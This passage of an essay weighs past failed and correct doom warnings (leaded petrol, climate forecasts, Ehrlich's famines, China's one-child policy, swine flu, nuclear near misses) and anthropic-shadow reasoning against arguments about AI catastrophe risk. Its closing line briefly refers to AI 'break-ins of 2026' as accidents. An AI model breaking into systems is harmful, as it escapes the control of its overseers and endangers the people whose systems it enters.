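Few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes, which helps explain why governments acted faster. But these three cases were chosen because the warnings were right, so they can't supply a success rate either. They do show that an early verdict can be misleading. In 1926 a sceptic could have listed the alarm over leaded petrol as a failed prediction and cited a government committee's report as proof. Most warnings of an AI catastrophe are less than twenty years old, and many concern systems that nobody has built yet.

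Climate models provide a more systematic record. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues searched the literature and tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the warming that followed, within the margins of error.

A climate model can mispredict temperature because its physics is wrong or because the modelers misjudged how much greenhouse gas people would emit. Hausfather and colleagues separated these errors by dividing each model's projected warming by the extra heating the modelers had assumed. Suppose a model assumes 2 units of extra heating and projects 1 degree of warming. If the actual figures are 1.5 units and 0.75 degrees, its temperature forecast was a third too high, but its ratio of half a degree per unit was right. Fourteen of the 17 projections agreed with observations on this test.

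In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen made the best-known forecast to overestimate global warming. His middle scenario projected about 50 percent more warming than occurred, mostly because he assumed that greenhouse gases would add more heat than they did. The Montreal Protocol cut CFCs to protect the ozone layer, but CFCs also trap heat, so the successful response to the ozone warning made Hansen's forecast look exaggerated.

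Forecasts of doom can therefore rest on good models, but this test covers only warming, not the damage it does. No similar test exists for AI risk. Forecasters can check predicted AI abilities against real ones, as climate scientists check temperatures, but nobody can yet check whether a very capable AI would cause a catastrophe.

### Warnings that were right about the change

Many old warnings sound silly because the feared change happened and people got used to it. In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), the blogger algon33 goes through examples that sceptics like to mock. Coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution, and machines did put textile workers out of work. Books did make people, or at least educated people, worse at reciting long poems from memory, as Socrates had feared.

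The post concedes that these changes did not bring all the dangers people had predicted, and algon33 thinks most of the changes were worth it. It also concedes that the predictions were vague. Someone who said coffee houses would help rebels organise would have been right, but people said coffee houses would destroy society. Algon33 adds that we judge the results by our own values, and that our ancestors might think we had lost a great deal.

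One reader objected that picking examples where the doomers were right is as poor a method as picking examples where they were wrong. The reader listed some failed predictions, such as the many dates preachers have set for the end of the world, and said that anyone who wants to rebut the sceptics needs unbiased data. Another reader pointed out that the post's examples are all predictions of moral decline, which is different from predicting extinction.

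Both objections are right. A warning that a technology will change society nearly always proves right, since most important technologies do. The post still fairly answers anyone who cites past fears about coffee or novels as proof that worried people imagine things, but its examples are not evidence that AI will kill anyone.

### False reassurance about AI

People who say that a danger is remote are making predictions too, but nobody seems to have counted these reassurances the way others have counted alarms. For AI, we have at least one good sample of forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected from superforecasters and experts in 2022. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

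| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. The experts did better on every test, but it is hard to say how much better. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts would have given this outcome about 65 times the probability that the other group did. But the results are closely related, because the same general improvement in AI lay behind them all. If we treat them as a single surprise and compare the average probabilities, the ratio is only about 2.5.

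The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So the lesson is narrower than "progress is always faster than people think". The people most worried about AI can also underestimate its progress, as the AI Futures Project did with the recent research speed-up.

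Underestimating what AI can do is different from underestimating how dangerous it is. An AI that wins a mathematics medal may be perfectly obedient, and more capable systems might also be better at understanding what people want. How far the surprise should change someone's estimate of the danger depends on why the estimate was low. We can write the risk as

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe, given very capable AI)

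Suppose two people both put the risk from AI this century at 0.1 percent. The first thinks very capable AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. The second thinks it has a 90 percent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, about a 0.11 percent chance of being dangerous. If fast progress convinces both that the chance of arrival is 90 percent, the first person's estimate of the risk should rise to 0.9 percent, while the second person's should stay the same.

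The tournament is therefore strong evidence against the reassurance that powerful AI is far away, but almost no evidence against the reassurance that people will be able to control it. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AI with general human-level ability exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

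### How many false alarms are worth tolerating

A smoke alarm that went off only when the house was certainly on fire would be useless, so people accept some false alarms from burnt toast. Decision theory gives a simple rule for how many to accept. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a precaution and L the loss that the precaution would prevent. Acting costs C. Not acting costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Acting is therefore the better choice when pL is greater than C, which means when

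p > C/L

If the loss is 50 times the cost of the precaution, C, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 warnings are false on average. Someone who acts on all 50 spends 50C and prevents one loss of 50C, so they break even. A record of 49 false alarms for each true one would look terrible, but it would be just good enough to justify acting on the warnings.

US weather forecasters already work with many false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74 percent of American tornado warnings over the previous five years were false, or nearly three for every correct one. Sheltering for half an hour is a minor inconvenience, whereas a tornado can kill.

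The swine flu alarm of 1976 shows how the rule applies to a more expensive precaution. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu virus similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Experts unanimously advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country, and he asked Congress for $135 million. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could prevent a loss of that size, the threshold for acting was a pandemic risk of between 1.9 and 3.5 percent. New strains had always caused epidemics before, so the experts had good reason to think the risk was higher.

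The epidemic never came. By mid-December, about 40 million people had been vaccinated, and officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme. Including the lawsuits that followed, the programme cost roughly $225 million, which raises the threshold to between 3.2 and 5.8 percent before counting the deaths. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was not obviously wrong, given what people knew at the time. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer. That would have cost less and hurt nobody if no epidemic came, but in a real epidemic the vaccine might have arrived too late.

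The simple rule leaves out the effect of a false alarm on the next warning. Studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found that people do not stop responding after false alarms. But one study of tornadoes found 29 to 40 percent more casualties in areas with many false alarms, and Trainor and colleagues found that people in such areas were less likely to take shelter. If each false alarm does additional damage D by making people ignore later warnings, the threshold becomes

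p > (C + D)/(L + D)

If L is 50 times C and D equals C, the threshold rises from 2 percent to about 4 percent. People who worry about AI therefore have a selfish reason not to exaggerate, since they may need the public to believe a later, better-founded warning.

Precautions may also fail. If a measure would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the threshold is ten times as high, or 20 percent in the example. A person could then accept Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent risk from AI and still reasonably reject the measure. A National Academies report lists other assumptions behind the case for accepting many false alarms, including that precautions do not divert significant resources from other uses and that removing one hazard does not create another.

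The rule also has a problem with human extinction, where the loss is so large that C/L is close to zero and almost any warning would justify almost any sacrifice. Colin Campbell thought running out of oil might lead to extinction, and a government that applied the rule carelessly would have had to treat his warning as an emergency. The rule can still help compare precautions if we ask how much each would reduce the risk and what other catastrophes it might cause. It also gives different answers for different requests. Testing an AI system before release costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. The Limits to Growth asked the world to stop growing, which could have kept billions of people poor. If that had cost half as much as a collapse, the threshold would have been 50 percent.

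### When the precaution does the harm

India had promoted birth control since 1952, and many Indian officials and foreign lenders thought population growth was keeping the country poor. In 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, and her son Sanjay pushed for mass sterilisation. Officials had sterilisation quotas, and some withheld pay, licences or food rations from men who refused. In some places the police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about 8 million people in the year to March 1977, around three quarters of them men. An official inquiry counted 1,774 deaths after the operations.

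The programme was much older than Ehrlich's book, so McKenzie goes too far in blaming it on Ehrlich's ideas. But Ehrlich had discussed a proposal to sterilise every Indian father of three or more children, and wrote that America should have supported it as "coercion in a good cause". That reasoning follows naturally from the decision rule when someone is sure the alternative is mass death.

The link to *The Limits to Growth* is closer in China, where officials acted on part of the book's argument, than in Europe, where governments rejected Mansholt's plans. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2003) argues that the core ideas of the one-child policy came from Western science, especially the Club of Rome's work of the early 1970s. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she follows those ideas to Song Jian, a leading missile scientist who attended an engineering congress in Helsinki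 in 1978.

Song picked up The Limits to Growth and Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* there, according to a Law & Liberty review of Greenhalgh's later book. Back in China, he reproduced their tables and images without naming the source. He apparently did not know that many Western scientists disputed the Club of Rome's findings. His group calculated that China's ideal population in 2080 would be 700 million or less, and that reaching it required a birth rate close to one child per woman. Greenhalgh argues that Song's standing as a defence scientist helped persuade China's leaders that nothing else would work.

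The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* asks whether China sought advice from Western scientists. China did not have to, since by Greenhalgh's account Song took the ideas and changed them himself. The science writer Matt Ridley complains that the Club of Rome has never acknowledged its part, as far as he can tell from its website.

*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) accepts that the book influenced Song's group but shows that it was far from the only cause of the policy. China had been enforcing limits on births since the early 1970s, usually two children in cities and three in the countryside. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed them to have abortions. The average number of children per woman fell from nearly six to fewer than three before the one-child policy began in 1980. China's leaders were already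 considering a one-child limit in 1978, and Song's projections gave them a scientific-sounding justification for going further.

China enforced its one-child policy brutally. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. Yet the birth rate fluctuated for most of the 1980s, and Whyte and colleagues attribute most of the later fall to economic growth. They think a two-child limit could have reduced births further with much less suffering. China's neighbours reached similarly low birth rates through economic growth and voluntary programmes.

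The Chinese government's claim that its one-child policy prevented 400 million births is a false claim of averted harm. The original study extended the 1950 to 1970 trend in birth rates in a straight line to 1998 and counted the shortfall from that line as prevented births, which gave 338 million. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million and credited all of it to the one-child policy, which began in 1980. But in 16 countries with similar birth rates in 1970, the average had fallen to about 22 births per 1,000 people by 1998, while the study assumed that China's rate would otherwise have been 28.

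The one-child policy is the sceptics' best evidence that heeding warnings can do harm. It fails the decision rule twice, because it did enormous harm and added little to what would have been prevented anyway. The people it harmed also had no say in the decision. Meadows and colleagues did not propose forced abortion, and they assumed voluntary birth control in at least one of their runs. But their first stabilised run simply sets births equal to deaths from 1975 onwards, and being able to set the birth rate in a model makes it easy to forget how a government would do it.

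Proposals for AI vary just as widely in how much harm they could do. Some would make companies test their systems or let outside inspectors in. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which could start a war. A high estimate of AI risk might easily justify testing and inspections without justifying airstrikes at all.

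Mistaken precautions can also be hard to end. Saccharin kept its American cancer warning until 2000, 23 years after Congress required it, although Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly. China kept the one-child policy for 35 years, about 25 of them after births had fallen below replacement level. An expiry date in an AI law would guard against this, but it would end the protection even if the danger turned out to be real.

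## Whether our survival biases the record of past warnings

Only living people can count how many past warnings came true, so no count will ever include a correct warning of human extinction. Some people conclude that we can learn nothing from the failure of past predictions of the end of the world, because anyone alive to check would find that they had all failed, however great the danger was. This supposed bias is called the anthropic shadow. It could apply to only a few of the predictions on the sceptics' lists, and there are good reasons to doubt that it applies even to those.

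The political scientist Ryan Briggs pointed out that people have often predicted the end of the world, or its transformation by gods, and that as far as we know they have always been wrong. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that we are only around to check a prediction of doomsday if it was wrong, so for all we know, doomsday preachers may be very good at predicting it.

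### The formula

In his doctoral dissertation at the London School of Economics, Bostrom (2000) developed a general theory of such biases, which he called observation selection effects. The standard illustration is a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who uses it catches only fish longer than six inches, so they cannot tell from the catch how many smaller fish are in the pond.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković applied the idea to disasters in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Three years later, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the bias its name and a simple model. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the probability that humanity survives such a catastrophe. There are three possible histories:

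- No catastrophe happens, with probability 1 − P.
- A catastrophe happens and people survive, with probability PQ.
- A catastrophe happens and nobody survives, with probability P(1 − Q).

Nobody can look back on the last of these. Among the histories that do contain people, the share with a catastrophe in them is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of striking a planet like ours (P = 0.5), and a struck planet's people have a 10 percent chance of surviving (Q = 0.1), then out of 1,000 such planets, it would strike 500 and kill everyone on 450. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or about 9 percent, would have a catastrophe in their past. According to Ćirković and his co-authors, survivors who relied on their own history would underestimate the probability of the catastrophe by a factor of 5.5.

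| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Share of survivors with one in their past, when P = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0 | 0% |

Ćirković and colleagues were mainly interested in asteroids, giant volcanic eruptions and exploding stars. Geologists estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth partly by counting craters, but nobody could find a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, since we would not be here. Ćirković's group thought we could learn little about man-made dangers from deep history. Other people extended the argument to failed prophecies.

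### Disasters with and without survivors

Sceptics' lists mix disasters that would kill everyone with ones that billions of people would survive. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor lists nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation, global warming and AI in a single paragraph. The formula gives very different results for these disasters because their values of Q differ.

A famine is extremely unlikely to kill everyone. The study *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans in every environment they live in and leave the rest unable to support themselves or have children. Famines also tend to end themselves, because the survivors have more land and food each.

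Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths in a world of about 3.5 billion people. Suppose his famines had killed 175 million, or 5 percent. We can then treat Q as the share of people left to look back, which is 0.95. If such a famine struck half of all planets like ours, about 49 percent of the people alive afterwards would have it in their history, compared with 50 percent if there were no survival bias. Because the bias is only about one percentage point, the absence of such a famine in the 1970s is real evidence against Ehrlich's prediction.

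Malthus has even less of an excuse, because he was describing the conditions people would live in. If he had been right, the world would be full of poor and hungry people who could confirm it. *The Limits to Growth* predicted a steep fall in population, but even if half of humanity died, a third of the survivors in the example would remember a collapse. If the world economy is still growing comfortably in 2072, defenders of the book won't be able to blame the anthropic shadow.

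Nuclear war is the only common entry on these lists for which the shadow might matter much. People sometimes argue that the Cold War cannot show whether deterrence worked, because if it had failed we would not be here to discuss it. Jeff Kaufman replied in a 2013 blog post, *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (mutually assured destruction), that a nuclear war would have killed billions but many people would have survived. The size of the bias therefore depends on how many people would be alive today if the war had happened, compared with how many are alive now.

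Survivorship bias matters in practice when we judge nuclear near misses. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false. Suppose there were ten such incidents. If each had a 25 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 0.75^10, or about 6 percent. If each had a 2 percent chance, the chance of avoiding war was about 82 percent. Peace is therefore about 14 times as likely under the lower risk, which, taken at face value, is evidence that the incidents were less dangerous than they looked.

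Kaufman's correction lowers the ratio from 14 to about 5 if we assume that a war would have left a quarter as many people alive today. Across many planets like ours, people who remember no war would then make up 19 percent of everyone alive if the incidents were very dangerous, and 95 percent if they were not. So even someone who believes in the anthropic shadow should take the long peace as fairly good evidence that Hans Morgenthau was too gloomy about nuclear war.

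### Why survival may still be evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct, even for disasters that nobody would survive. He accepts the formula but thinks people use it to answer the wrong question. The formula is for calculating what survivors should expect to find in their past, given the true risk P, but we know our past and want to estimate P.

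Suppose that nine in ten eruptions of a certain kind would end all life, and that a geologist finds exactly one in the last eleven periods. The formula suggests that the chance of an eruption in each period was 1 in 2 rather than 1 in 11, because survivors who had faced a 1 in 2 chance would typically find about one eruption in eleven periods. Given that life survived, the geologist's finding is about four times as likely if the chance was 1 in 2 as it is if the chance was 1 in 11.

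But life was far more likely to survive eleven periods if eruptions were rare. If the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11, life survives all eleven 39 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 in 2, it survives 0.14 percent of the time, about 280 times less often. Dividing 280 by 4 gives odds of roughly 70 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. A geologist who counted eruptions and ignored survival would get the same odds. The shadow appears only if we use our survival to explain the quiet record without also counting it as evidence that eruptions are rare.

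Thomas makes the same point with two characters. Jack lives on Earth, where volcanic eruptions can end all life, and Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, where they can't. If life on Earth had ended, Jill could have discovered it, so no selection effect distorts her view and she should trust the record. Jack has the same record and knows everything relevant that she knows, and Thomas sees no reason why being Jack should give him any more evidence about volcanoes.

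The fishing net analogy is misleading here because we assume that the size of the net's holes has nothing to do with the fish. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish. Our existence is more like this second net, since it depends on how dangerous the world has been.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a catastrophe that kills nobody but sometimes turns the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But they should not adjust their estimate, because once they have counted the catastrophes, the colour of the sky is no further evidence about the rate.

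This also answers the joke about doomsday preachers. If each of 20 independent warnings of extinction had an even chance of being right, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving them all. If each had a 1 percent chance of being right, humanity's chance of survival would have been about 82 percent. Survivors always find that past warnings of extinction were wrong, but hardly anyone would survive 20 warnings if each were likely to be right.

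### Reasoning about one's own existence

One reader of *Against Anthropic Shadow* objected that seeing a blue sky is different from being alive, because people could have seen a green sky but nobody could have observed their own absence. The reader proposed treating survival as certain, whatever the risk was, before interpreting the record. That approach does restore the anthropic shadow, but the reader later withdrew the argument.

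The rule that survival is not evidence leads to bad decisions. Suppose you must play Russian roulette twice, with two identical-looking guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. Under the rule, you have no reason to prefer the gun in your hand, and you would switch for a penny. A player who always switches survives both rounds about once in 1,000 games, while a player who keeps the same gun survives about half of them. Critics on LessWrong call the shadow inconsistent for a related reason. A player planning the game in advance would rightly decide to keep a gun that had not fired, but the rule makes the same player indifferent between the guns after the first round.

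A more respectable way to defend the anthropic shadow is to suppose that the universe contains a vast number of inhabited planets. Somebody is then bound to survive, and it is less obvious what we learn from being among the survivors. Philosophers have proposed two main rules for such cases. The self-sampling assumption is that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class. The self-indication assumption is that our existence is also evidence that there are many observers.

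Suppose a cold war has either a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on a planet, and we initially think the two figures equally likely. We then find that we have survived a cold war. The table gives the odds in favour of the lower risk, assuming that on a planet that survives, as many people live after the cold war as before it.

| Rule | If ours is the only inhabited planet | If a vast number of planets face the same risk |
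|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, from people who live after a cold war | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, from people who live before or after one | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

Only one entry shows the full shadow, in which our survival gives us no information about the risk, and it requires both a very large number of planets and a reference class limited to observers at our own stage of history. *Against Anthropic Shadow* comes to the same conclusion, and its writer doubts that anyone could define the "same" stage for aliens. Bostrom, who helped to describe the shadow, held that we should trust this kind of reasoning only when it doesn't depend much on the choice of reference class, and the shadow fails that test because it does.

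He had used that test to reject the Doomsday Argument, an older claim that humanity will probably die out soon. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Being among the first 200 billion is unsurprising if only 200 billion people will ever live, but it looks like a 1 in 1,000 coincidence if 200 trillion will. The self-sampling assumption, applied to everyone who ever lives, therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1.

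A similar worry applies to Thomas's comparison of Jack and Jill, because an eruption that ends life on Earth also changes how many people will ever exist. His answer relies on *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021), which develops a version of the philosopher David Lewis's principle that we should usually match our confidence in an event to its known chance. If we know a coin is fair, we should be 50 percent confident of heads, even if tails would lead to a much larger population. Thomas admits that this step will be controversial, but it seems much safer than the alternative, which would make our estimate of an ordinary coin toss depend on how many people will be born because of it.

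### Attempts to avoid the bias

Several researchers have tried to estimate the risk of extinction in ways that would work even if our survival biases the record of past disasters. Physicists had argued that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon with far more energy for billions of years without destroying them. Ćirković and his co-authors objected that this proves nothing if a disaster would have left nobody to notice it.

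Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, used the age of the Earth instead. They were most concerned with vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If it were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated that catastrophes that permanently sterilise a planet happen less than once in a billion years on average. Nature also produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so they put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

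*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* points out that their argument works only if the catastrophe also stops new planets from forming. Otherwise a planet that forms late is as likely to last long enough to produce observers as one that forms early. Vacuum decay would stop planets from forming, but hostile robots, another danger on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, would probably invade a planet only after it had formed. Thomas thinks they didn't need to use the Earth's late formation. At the 95 percent level, it shows that sterilising events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average, while the survival of our part of the universe for 13.7 billion years gives a higher minimum of 4.5 billion.

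Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is μ, the chance of lasting t years is roughly

e^(−μt)

If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than one chance in a million of surviving the 200,000 years they have, so the risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, they would have had one chance in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

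They then checked whether this bias could be hiding a higher risk of extinction. A species may need a long time to develop science, so any species that can date its own fossils would find that it had a long history, even if the risk of extinction had been high. They modelled the development of science in four ways: as a single lucky event, as an event that becomes more likely over time, as a series of events, and as a process that always takes the same time. With a single lucky event, the bias changed their limits on the extinction risk by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and would have short histories.

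Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that a large bias was possible only in models where science almost never arrives early, and they considered those models implausible. Some human groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread elsewhere, so an earlier start to science does not seem impossible. The researchers' limits on the human extinction rate also fit the fossil record of other mammals, where we can count the species that died out.

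None of this covers nuclear war, man-made climate change or AI, because our ancestors did not face them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that these dangers are greater than the natural ones. If the chance of nuclear war in 1962 was a third, and only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes together.

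### The shadow and AI

The shadow is a much weaker defence for people who worry about AI than it first appears. It can't explain the failed predictions of famine, exhausted resources or computer failure, because many people would have survived to confirm them. Suppose a sceptic lists 20 false alarms, five of which concerned disasters with no survivors. Even if we accept the shadow completely and exclude those five, the chance that the next alarm is true, calculated by Laplace's rule, rises only from 4.5 to 5.9 percent.

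The anthropic shadow also does not show that anything is dangerous. At most, it makes part of the record uninformative, so someone who already thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely for other reasons could accept the argument without changing their mind.

Sceptics gain little from refuting the claim that survival biases the record, though. Survival is evidence about the dangers people have lived through. Two hundred thousand years without extinction is therefore an excellent reason not to worry about asteroids, but it can't show whether we would survive an AI that is better than people at everything, because no such AI has existed yet.

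If much more capable AI systems arrive and people are still here years later, that will be evidence of safety, just as the harmless releases of earlier models are. Dismissing it because we could not have observed anything else would be a mistake. Meanwhile, smaller AI accidents, including the break-ins of 2026, leave everyone alive to study them, so no selection effect hides them from either side of the debate.
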